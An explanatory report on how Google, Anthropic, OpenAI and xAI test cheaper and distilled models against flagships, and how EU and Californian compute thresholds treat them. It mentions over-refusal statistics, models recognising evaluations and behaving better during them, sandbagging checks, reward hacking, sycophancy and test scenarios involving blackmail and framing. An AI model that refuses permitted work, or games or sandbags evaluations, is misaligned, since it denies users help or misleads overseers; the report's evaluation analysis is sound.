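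A month later, Google again relied on an earlier model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses the 3.7 Flash assessment because the company had found no material increase in the relevant abilities. A recent Flash model is a better reference than an older Pro, but 3.7 Flash had already reached alert thresholds in two domains, so a small improvement in either would matter more. Google had run extra cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash after earlier models reached the cyber alert threshold. It reported no extra tests for 3.8 Flash in either domain, although the unpublished assessments behind its conclusion may have included some.

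### Content-safety tests on each release

Google has tested all of these models for ordinary harmful content. Its automated tests count safety policy violations in response to text, multilingual and image prompts. They also count unjustified refusals of borderline but acceptable requests. The table shows the change from the previous model in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

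| Model and comparison | Text | Multilingual | Image | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash vs 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite vs 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash vs 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite vs 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +5.32 |
| 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
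| 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Most changes were improvements or small losses. The largest loss in policy compliance was in 3.8 Flash, which violated policy more often in multilingual tests. Google called the 5.4-point regression slight, though it was about as large as the improvement Google had reported for 3.6 Flash. Google offers 3.8 Flash in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, its conversational search, so many people who don't write in English will use it. Finding this regression required testing Flash itself in languages other than English.

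An earlier Flash model had also regressed. In spring 2025, Google reported that an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash violated Google's policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, by 4.1 percentage points in response to text and 9.6 points in response to images. Google attributed part of the increase to false positives but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced prohibited content when users explicitly asked for it.

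These figures are hard to interpret because Google publishes only the differences. An increase of 5.4 points could take a violation rate from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. Google also revises its tests between releases and warns against comparing results across cards, so adding up the changes gives only a rough idea of the trend. In all seven cards, Google says a manual review found the losses to be overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Because the wording is always the same, readers can't tell whether the review of 3.8 Flash found anything different.

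Human red-teamers also checked that each model met Google's launch requirements for child safety. From 3.5 Flash onwards, they compared the cheaper models with 3.1 Pro when looking for problems outside the written policies, and found no egregious concerns. This is the only direct comparison with a Pro model in the content-safety sections. The automated tests compare each cheap model with its predecessor, so they can't show whether Flash is less safe than Pro.

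### Gemini 4 and the limits of a flagship reference

Google's flagship testing became much more extensive with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes elicitation, independent outside testing and a check for deliberate underperformance in the CBRN tests. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the report has 217 pages and the model card has 14. He judged Argon much stronger than 3.8 Flash in nearly every way, but complained that Google switched between 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro as the comparison model so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them). A cheap model's safety scores can therefore look better or worse depending on which older model the developer compares them with.

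In several domains, Google couldn't rule out that Argon had reached a frontier threshold, so Argon's results can't show that a smaller model falls below it.

Google released its next cheaper model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in November. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, called it Google's "daily driver" for multi-step work by AI agents. Hydrogen scored 51 at its default reasoning effort and 54 at its highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many capability tests (Hindustan Times, *Google's Gemini Hydrogen is a considerable leap for lighter, workhorse AI models*). Argon had scored 50. Hydrogen scored 57% on a test of command-line work, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash (Kumari, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model*).

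Neither of Google's earlier arguments fits these numbers well. Hydrogen is not clearly less capable than Argon, and it is far ahead of 3.8 Flash in at least one area related to hacking. Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer flagship that scored 60 on the same index, could serve as an upper limit, but only in domains where Carbon is below the threshold. A general index is also weak evidence about biology or cyber skills.

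Frequent releases leave less time for long tests. Google Cloud lists Hydrogen as a "short-term release", according to Hindustan Times, so Google could replace the model before a months-long study is finished.

### Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus

Anthropic has tested each model, but with varying methods. Its May 2025 system card covered both Opus 4 and the cheaper Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested for severe risks, violations of its usage policy, safety in coding and computer use, and reward hacking (finding shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing the task). It also carried out a detailed alignment assessment and a model welfare assessment. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 of the card's 122 pages on frontier risks, 29 on alignment and 2 on outside evaluations. Anthropic used the results of its tests to place Opus 4 under a stricter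 safety standard than Sonnet 4.

Anthropic tested Haiku 4.5, the small model it released in October 2025, in nearly all the same areas as its larger models. It assessed the model's safeguards, behaviour as an agent, alignment, welfare, reward hacking and potential to help produce dangerous weapons. The closest model in time to compare it with is Sonnet 4.5, a larger model released about two weeks earlier.

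| Area | Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenarios | Both models often remarked that they were being tested, and Anthropic withheld Haiku's full results for this reason |
| Automated alignment tests | Haiku had a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour, according to Anthropic |
| Protections against severe misuse | AI Safety Level 2 for Haiku, the stricter Level 3 for Sonnet |

The extreme scenarios involve blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic said the suite consisted of many similar versions of three core situations, so it expected Haiku to recognise most of them as tests even when the model didn't say so. Running the full flagship suite on a small model therefore gave no usable result, because the suite no longer worked well on either model.

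Haiku behaved better than the larger Sonnet on Anthropic's automated alignment measure, so a developer that applied Sonnet's rate to Haiku would have overestimated its misbehaviour. Haiku's advantage is uncertain, though, because a model that recognises tests may behave better during them than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's testing of Haiku differs most from its testing of stronger models in how much human work goes into the weapons tests. Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, got only the automated tests because Anthropic judged it "not at the frontier".

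Automated tests are a reasonable first step for a weak model, but Haiku 5.5 is weak mainly in comparison with Anthropic's other models. It scored 1620 on a test of knowledge work and GPT-6 Luna scored 1437, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*. On a computer-use test, Haiku scored 74% and Luna scored 48.9%. OpenAI rates Luna High for both biological and cyber risk. The comparison shows that a model described as "not at the frontier" can have considerable abilities, but it doesn't prove that Haiku needed human trials, because the companies define their risk thresholds differently and neither benchmark measures weapons knowledge.

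Anthropic partly offset the lighter testing of Haiku 5.5 with biology safeguards similar to those of Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. These safeguards allow research questions but limit requests that Anthropic considers likely to cause harm. If the automated tests missed a dangerous ability, a user would still have to get past the safeguards to use it.

Anthropic's approach to cybersecurity was looser. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* describes Haiku 5.5 as the first Haiku with built-in safeguards against a narrow set of high-risk cyber requests. These safeguards are stricter than the measures on Haiku 4.5 but more permissive than those on Anthropic's other recent models, so an error in the cyber tests would have greater consequences than one in the biology tests. Anthropic also reported that Haiku 5.5 did better than Haiku 4.5 in all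 its alignment evaluations. It took fewer misaligned actions and was less willing to assist misuse. That comparison doesn't show how Haiku compares with a Sonnet or Opus model.

Anthropic's testing of Sonnet, its middle tier, is closer to what flagships get. In June 2026 it tested Sonnet 5 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, even though the model didn't advance the company's capability frontier. It rated the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic would have missed that increase if it had skipped the assessment because stronger Opus and Mythos models already existed.

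For Sonnet 5.5, released that autumn, Anthropic used the same kind of biology safeguards as for Opus 5 and tighter cyber restrictions than for Haiku 5.5. This is consistent with the model's abilities, since it scored less than two points below Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's general capability index. Although Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token, testing it much less than Opus would be hard to justify on grounds of capability.

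Anthropic also uses reference models for expensive releases. In July 2026, it noted that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, its most capable model on general sale at the time, which it had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison supported Opus 5's rating, but Anthropic also examined the model's own behaviour and reported no new concerning alignment properties. Examining behaviour gives stronger evidence of alignment than capability alone, because two equally capable models can differ in how readily they deceive a user or exceed their instructions.

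### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, which Anthropic offers at two access tiers. Fable 5, the public version, has tighter safeguards than Mythos 5, which is for trusted partners.

Test results can transfer much more safely between Fable and Mythos than between Opus and Haiku, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. A capability test run with the safeguards off applies to both, so Anthropic doesn't need to measure the model's knowledge of pathogens twice. A behaviour test on the bare model also applies to both if the system prompt and other settings match. An attacker who defeated all of Fable's extra safeguards would have roughly the abilities that Mythos offers its partners, so tests of Mythos, the less restricted version, are a good guide to the worst case for the public one.

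Tests of the safeguards don't transfer this way. A classifier that blocks 99% of dangerous requests to Fable provides no protection on Mythos if Anthropic has removed it there. The risk on Mythos depends more on how Anthropic chooses its partners and monitors their use. Each version needs its own attack tests and a check that requests reach the intended safeguards.

### xAI and the developers of open-weight models

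xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published separate tests for a fast model. Its flagship at the time was Grok 4, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August 2025, divides the main risks into malicious use and loss of control. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported tests of the cheaper model in three areas: its potential for abuse, its concerning tendencies and its dual-use capabilities, which are abilities with both legitimate and harmful applications. The company didn't simply refer readers to the Grok 4 results.

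xAI tested a version of Grok 4 Fast that was close to final but not identical to the release. For API customers, xAI adds a fixed opening to the system prompt that reminds the model of its safety policy, and filters incoming requests for abuse. These measures could make the product safer than the model alone, but they could also be weaker than safety training, because a reminder at the start of a prompt may have less influence late in a long conversation. A refusal rate for this model is therefore most useful if xAI specifies whether the reminder and filters were on.

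xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the company again tested for malicious use and loss of control, and assessed dual-use capabilities in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI offers the model in two modes, one with a single agent and one in which several agents work on a problem together. As with OpenAI's Pro modes, tests of a single agent can't set an upper limit for the multi-agent mode.

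Developers of open-weight models have to rely more on testing before release because they can't add a classifier to every copy of the model. This applies to Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, and to the downloadable models of Mistral, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba's Qwen team. People who have the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals, so the most informative test of an open-weight model includes trying to do this.

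The keyword counts in Chae and colleagues' survey of open-weight model cards can't show whether a small Qwen or Mistral model received the same tests as a larger one from the same company. They also can't show whether a developer tested each size or copied the same warning into every card. Customers choosing among several sizes should look for scores on the exact model they plan to download, at the same numerical precision if the developer offers a quantized version.

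### Comparison across developers

The table lists the examples from Google, Anthropic and xAI alongside OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.6 Luna. A dash means the published tests discussed above include no example, though the developer may have done such work privately.

| Developer and models | Tested on the model itself | Tested in part or with lighter methods | Based on a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
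| Google: Gemini 3 to 3.8 Flash | Content safety and human red-teaming on every release; all frontier domains on 3.7 Flash | Cybersecurity on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash | Remaining frontier results, from 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro or 3.7 Flash |
| Google: 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Content safety and human red-teaming | — | All frontier results, from 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic: Haiku 4.5 and 5.5 | Alignment, safety as an agent, resistance to misuse | Chemical and biological abilities on 5.5, with automated tests only | — |
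| Anthropic: Sonnet 5 | Severe risks under the company's framework, including alignment | — | — |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Luna | Content rules, prompt injection, High-level biology and cyber tests | AI self-improvement | Critical-level cyber rating, from Sol |
| xAI: Grok 4 Fast | Abuse potential, concerning tendencies, dual-use capabilities | — | — |

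## What company frameworks and laws require for smaller models

Google rated Gemini 3.6 Flash largely from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was consistent with its safety framework, which lets the company judge whether a later model has changed enough to need a full assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic also have discretion over how closely they examine a cheaper model. Laws in the EU and California instead rely mainly on thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. A small model distilled from a flagship can fall far below these thresholds even if it has learned much of what the flagship can do.

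### When a company's own framework calls for a full evaluation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) set out when each company evaluates a model for severe risks.

| Company | New frontier model | Update to a model | Less capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Every frontier model" it plans to release | If capability rises unexpectedly, or new conditions of use make earlier reports inapplicable | Distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
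| Google | Before the first external release | If a material gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk | Google "may" check whether a full assessment is needed |
| Anthropic | Separate analysis if "significantly more capable" than all models already analysed | Same test | Included in the next periodic Risk Report |

OpenAI's general rule covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on a deployment's protections and how well they work. A cheap model can therefore fall outside the framework because it is too weak to reach a threshold or because an existing report already addresses its risks. The second reason became important once OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High. With a report on Sol's protections,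 OpenAI could argue that an equally protected Luna raised no new risk. That argument is weaker for the Luna OpenAI sells, because it lacks Sol's activation classifiers.

Under a footnote in the framework, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless the company has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. In April 2025 the footnote covered most of what OpenAI might release, because the company had not yet found any of its models capable enough to pose severe risks. It doesn't cover a model distilled from Sol or Astra, because both are above the High threshold.

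A small model that the framework covers must go through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Testers use the highest-capability settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether to order a "deep dive" with human experts, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", so it could test a minor release without reporting the outcome.

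The framework is overdue for revision. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra Critical on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. By November, the company had added a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these reviews as part of its work on frontier models, so it is unclear how much of the process a new Luna would go through.

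Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. A large improvement isn't enough on its own, which helps explain why 3.6 Flash didn't receive a full assessment even though it beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark the two shared. To judge whether a change is material, Google considers the model's origins, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run light versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

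Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with its immediate predecessor. This helps guard against gradual drift, because five small improvements could each look immaterial on their own but add up against a fixed baseline. The protection works only if Google reports the comparison or applies it strictly in private. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the April update an improvement overall, but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same criticism applies to OpenAI, whose own panel decides which models are covered.

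Anthropic's policy gives the firmest guarantee that a cheap model will be examined. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly available models, with evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour. It expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". The commitment covers Haiku as well as Opus, but Anthropic could meet much of it for Haiku by explaining why its analysis of a larger model also applies.

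The guarantee can take months to have any effect. A Risk Report may cover only the models on sale at a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a small model just after that date, and the next report came six months after the last, about seven months could pass before the model appeared in one. A model withdrawn in the meantime might never appear. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner only if a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, which a new Haiku is unlikely to be. In practice, its system cards fill most of this gap.

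Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a report has important redactions and covers a model that either could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or meets an alternative test based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". A cheap model wouldn't trigger such a review, but if a flagship did, the reviewers would receive every section of the report, including any on the cheap model.

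### The EU's threshold and its lighter route

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply general-purpose AI models and requires more of them when a model poses "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the compute thresholds as 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Above the lower threshold, providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Above the higher threshold, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

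A model above the higher threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act lets it consider benchmark results and the number of users, so a cheap model with a very large audience could become subject to the heavier duties even if its training used little computation. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice give OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the stronger models they had in mind.

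The Act counts computation cumulatively, and its recitals include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by another model). The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further work on the same pre-trained model as part of that model's life cycle, so a developer that prunes or quantizes its own flagship can't escape the threshold by counting only the computation used for compression. Under the guidelines, a different company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

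For models above the threshold, developers can use the Code's lighter "similarly safe or safer" route. The cheaper model must pass the comparison on light benchmarks and risks, and it needs a reference model that has already been shown to comply with the Code and whose design the developer knows well enough to make the comparison. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki notes that the route therefore mostly suits models from the same provider. Anthropic could compare Sonnet with Opus in detail, but not with a closed Google model.

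A model that qualifies is spared several duties:

- The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access those evaluators would otherwise receive, which includes the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures.
- It doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
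- It can skip some routine updates. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company commits to deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and plans no update for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

Waiving outside evaluation is the largest concession. Light benchmarks can show that Sonnet has less virology knowledge than Opus, but they are poor at detecting odd behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Evaluators with access to a model's internals are among the people most likely to find it.

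The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also makes a smaller concession on methods, allowing a less advanced method of assessment if that method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A developer could use this for a very weak model even without a suitable flagship to compare it with. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that make no systemic-risk models may also voluntarily sign the safety chapter and specify which of their models they will apply it to.

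### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. As in the EU, the count for a pruned flagship includes the compute used to train the flagship. SB 53 has no separate provision for a new model trained on a flagship's outputs.

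A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or a minimum depth. A company can therefore comply by running undemanding tests if its framework requires nothing more, although the public will be able to see that it did so.

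OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both the Californian law and the EU Code, and it covers the models that those rules define by compute. The company's voluntary Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold, so it can require testing of a small model that the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't cover. OpenAI says it may also run "light touch" evaluations when it updates a covered model or suspects that the risks have changed.

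New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments with legislators that brought it much closer to California's law. Summaries of the June version are therefore an unreliable guide to the Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. How the final Act treats a distilled model depends on whether its definition of a frontier model mentions distillation and whose computation it counts. The same would be true of Illinois's SB 315.

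### A distilled model under each regime

Suppose a developer trains a flagship with 500 billion active parameters on 70 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds every threshold above. The developer rates the flagship High for biology. It then trains a new 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, partly on answers the flagship wrote. The student's own training takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the EU's higher threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

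The total depends heavily on how much of the teacher's work a regulator includes.

| Computation counted | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Plus the flagship writing 1 trillion tokens of answers | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Student's training, plus the flagship giving probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
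| Student's training, plus the flagship's own training | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The EU counts synthetic data toward its threshold, which clearly includes the answers the flagship wrote. It is less clear whether token probabilities also count as synthetic data, so two students of the same size could fall on different sides of the threshold because one learned from finished answers and the other from the teacher's full probabilities. Neither the EU's nor California's rules clearly count the teacher's own training toward a newly trained student's total.

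The table below lists the duties and includes only the written answers. The first three rows assume that the developer has adopted the named company's framework.

| Regime | What the developer has to do for the student |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Run automated tests if the student might reach High and existing safeguards don't cover the risk; the footnote on compression gives no exemption |
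| Google's framework | Nothing fixed; the company may check whether a full assessment is needed |
| Anthropic's policy | Include the student in the next Risk Report, perhaps grouped with similar models |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, but no severe-risk evaluation unless the Commission designates the model |
| EU Code's lighter route | Nothing, because the route is for models that already count as posing systemic risk |
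| California's SB 53 | No transparency report for this model; the flagship's duties remain |

New York's 2025 clause wouldn't have covered the student model either. Training the model would take about 500,000 chip-hours on accelerators that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $1 million, a fifth of the clause's minimum. A definition like California's would also exclude the model. Only a distillation clause with a much lower minimum, or no minimum, would bring it under the Act.

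The lighter EU route therefore matters less for the cheapest models than Siméon Campos's example of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku suggests. A developer needs it only for smaller models that still cross 10²⁵ operations. A model with 42 billion active parameters reaches that level after training on about 40 trillion tokens, so some inexpensive models could cross it through long training alone, though outsiders usually can't tell which ones do.

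If the developer instead made its cheap model by pruning the flagship, both the EU and California would count the flagship's 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations toward the pruned model's total, even if that model ended up no larger or more capable than the student. California would also require a new transparency report if the pruning amounted to a substantial modification. The pruned model would then face stricter requirements than the student because of how the developer made it, although a user with bad intentions could get the same help from either.

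### Training compute as the trigger

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can predict before training begins whether it will cross it. The EU relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. Computation is also hard to dispute, because a regulator can compare a company's figure with its chip purchases, cloud bills and training logs without the two sides having to agree on what makes a model dangerous. A university or start-up that could never afford 10²⁵ operations knows that it is exempt from the heaviest duties without commissioning a biology test.

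Distillation makes training compute a weaker guide to capability. A student model learns from the results of its teacher's training without repeating the work, so its own compute understates what went into it. In the worked example, which is an extreme case, the student uses about 0.3% of its teacher's compute. Users can also get more from a small model by letting it reason longer, and none of that computation counts as training. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Luna a High rating in biology under its own framework. If the model's training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it was outside California's definition of a frontier model at the time.

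Low training compute is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe if it was distilled from a frontier model. The distilled model may still be less dangerous than its teacher, since it usually lacks some of the teacher's ability.

Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy fix, since rules written for frontier developers would then apply to many ordinary models just because one distilled model of the same size might be dangerous. To cover the student in the example, legislators would have to set the threshold below 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with roughly 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about that many, and few people would now consider it a catastrophic risk.

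Another option is to base the duties on capability. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and the threshold is meant to determine whether testing is required. OpenAI's rule for distilled models has this problem, because a developer can't identify an "unexpectedly significant" increase without measuring the model in some way. A law written like that would reward companies for not testing, unless it also required a basic test of every model.

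Google's checks for material change and the Code's light benchmarks suggest a way to avoid this circularity. A company first runs a short automated test, and the result decides whether months of expert testing follow. But a company can choose an easy first test or overlook an awkward result, so a legal version would need an agreed set of benchmarks and a way for a regulator to check the scores.

Adding a rule based on a model's origins would be better than lowering the compute threshold. A developer knows before training whether it plans to use a frontier model's outputs, and its data records can confirm this later. The law could require the short automated test for any commercial model distilled from one above the threshold, and full evaluation only for distilled models that do well on that test. New York's 2025 clause also relied on a model's origins but imposed the full set of duties,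 which may be why legislators added a cost floor that the example falls below.

A small model's origins are easiest to establish when the same company owns both it and the flagship. A different company can collect a flagship's answers through an API, sometimes against the provider's terms, and has little reason to admit it. The flagship's developer may notice unusual traffic but can't be sure what someone trained on the answers. For models trained this way, a regulator would have to rely on training compute, the light tests, or a power like the Commission's to designate a model once its abilities or popularity have become obvious.

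## Does a flagship's result limit what a cheaper model can do?

The argument for clearing a cheaper model based on a flagship's tests is logically valid, so it can go wrong only if a premise is false. Testers may have underestimated the flagship, or the cheaper model may be better at one dangerous task. The comparison is also per attempt, but someone with a fixed budget can afford many more attempts with the cheaper model.

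### How well the order holds within a family

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 support the premise that cheaper models are weaker. Sol did better than Terra, and Terra better than Luna, on both the hacking puzzles and ExploitGym. Sol still led on ExploitGym when OpenAI plotted success against the number of tokens each model wrote, so its advantage didn't come just from writing more.

Sol also did better than Luna in the August tests on simulated networks, with 10 successes in 12 compared with 8 in 13, but chance alone could easily produce that gap.

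Terra scored highest of the three models on one biology test, at 84.1%. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI suspects that it has become so easy that it can't separate strong models. To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI also counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%. Terra may therefore have scored highest because it refused more often, so its lead doesn't show that it knows more biology than Sol.

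In October, GPT-6.1 Terra beat GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs twice as much per token, on a test of writing code for scientific research, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI still recommends Sol for the most complex coding tasks.

Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness but similar on stealth. Google covers these two closely related skills with a single threshold. Pro's result could have set a reasonable upper limit for Flash on stealth but not on situational awareness.

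How the models rank can also depend on how hard the questions are. Google DeepMind published scores on a bioinformatics test that separates problems human experts could solve from ones they found difficult.

| Model | Solvable problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87.1% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.8% | 49.4% |

The models' ranking on the difficult problems is the exact reverse of their ranking on the solvable ones. These models come from three companies, and models from one family may differ less. But the result is a reason for caution about the light benchmarks that the Code accepts as evidence of similarity, because two models can score almost the same on easier questions and nearly ten points apart on the hard ones, which are more relevant to a danger threshold.

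The newest flagship's score isn't always the best upper limit either. On a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, Sol scored 48.0%, the highest in its family but lower than GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks the difference could be noise. A cautious developer would compare a small model with the highest score in the domain from any of its fully tested models.

### When testers underestimate the flagship

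OpenAI warns that its capability tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, because better prompts, fine-tuning or longer runs could reveal more. Its finding that Sol could not produce a critical-severity attack on hardened software applies to "standard configurations".

How much a missed ability matters for a cheaper model depends on the gap between the two models. Let F be the flagship's measured ability, e the ability that testers failed to draw out, d the cheaper model's true shortfall against the flagship, and T the threshold. The cheaper model is below the threshold if:

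F + e − d < T

Suppose the flagship scores 60 on some scale, the threshold is 70, and testers missed 15 points of its ability. Its true level is 75, so the developer was wrong to clear it. A small model 20 points weaker is at 55, still below the threshold, but one only 3 points weaker is at 72, above it. Real abilities don't lie on a single scale, but the example shows why a flagship's result is safer to apply to Luna than to Terra, and why a near miss by the flagship, like Sol's on the virus-shell test, should worry a developer.

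A result inferred from another model's tests should therefore be held with less confidence than the original result. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at least in its wording, when it stated that Gemini 3.1 Pro "did not reach" any critical capability level and that Flash-Lite was "unlikely to reach" one.

### Ruling a danger out and finding it present

A flagship's result can show that a cheaper model isn't dangerous, but not that it is. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and a few weeks later it rated the model Critical. Neither statement determined the ratings of OpenAI's cheaper models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol and Luna below Critical, but in October it rated GPT-6.1 Terra Critical, although Terra cost only a tenth as much per token as Astra. OpenAI gave Terra the protections it had built for Astra.

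GPT-5.6 Luna's High cyber rating is a similar case at a lower threshold. Luna scored below GPT-5.5 on the hacking puzzles, but GPT-5.5 was also rated High, and Luna was still capable enough to reach the High threshold. A lower score than the previous flagship's is therefore reassuring only if that flagship was below the threshold.

If a small model crosses a danger threshold, any model at least as capable in that domain must cross it too. A developer that gets a surprising result from a small model should therefore recheck the larger models it has already cleared, because the earlier tests may have missed something.

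A flagship's result can limit only what a cheaper model is able to do, so the cheaper model may still behave less safely. In a stress test of safety during computer use, GPT-6 Astra failed 2.4% of the time and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol failed 17.4% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*.

### Many cheap attempts for the price of one

Suppose a flagship completes a task 30% of the time at $10 per attempt, and a small model completes it 5% of the time at $0.50. The flagship is six times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. But $10 also pays for 20 attempts with the small model. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is:

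1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The small model needs seven attempts, costing $3.50 in total, to match the flagship's 30%. The flagship would rank first in a test that gives each model one attempt, but the small model would rank first with a budget of $10 per model.

Price differences between real models can be large enough for this to matter. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 68.1% of the tasks in a science coding test at $23.80 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $5.47 per task. Four attempts with Sol therefore cost less than one with Astra, and under the same assumptions, Sol would need a success rate of only about 25% per attempt to match Astra's score.

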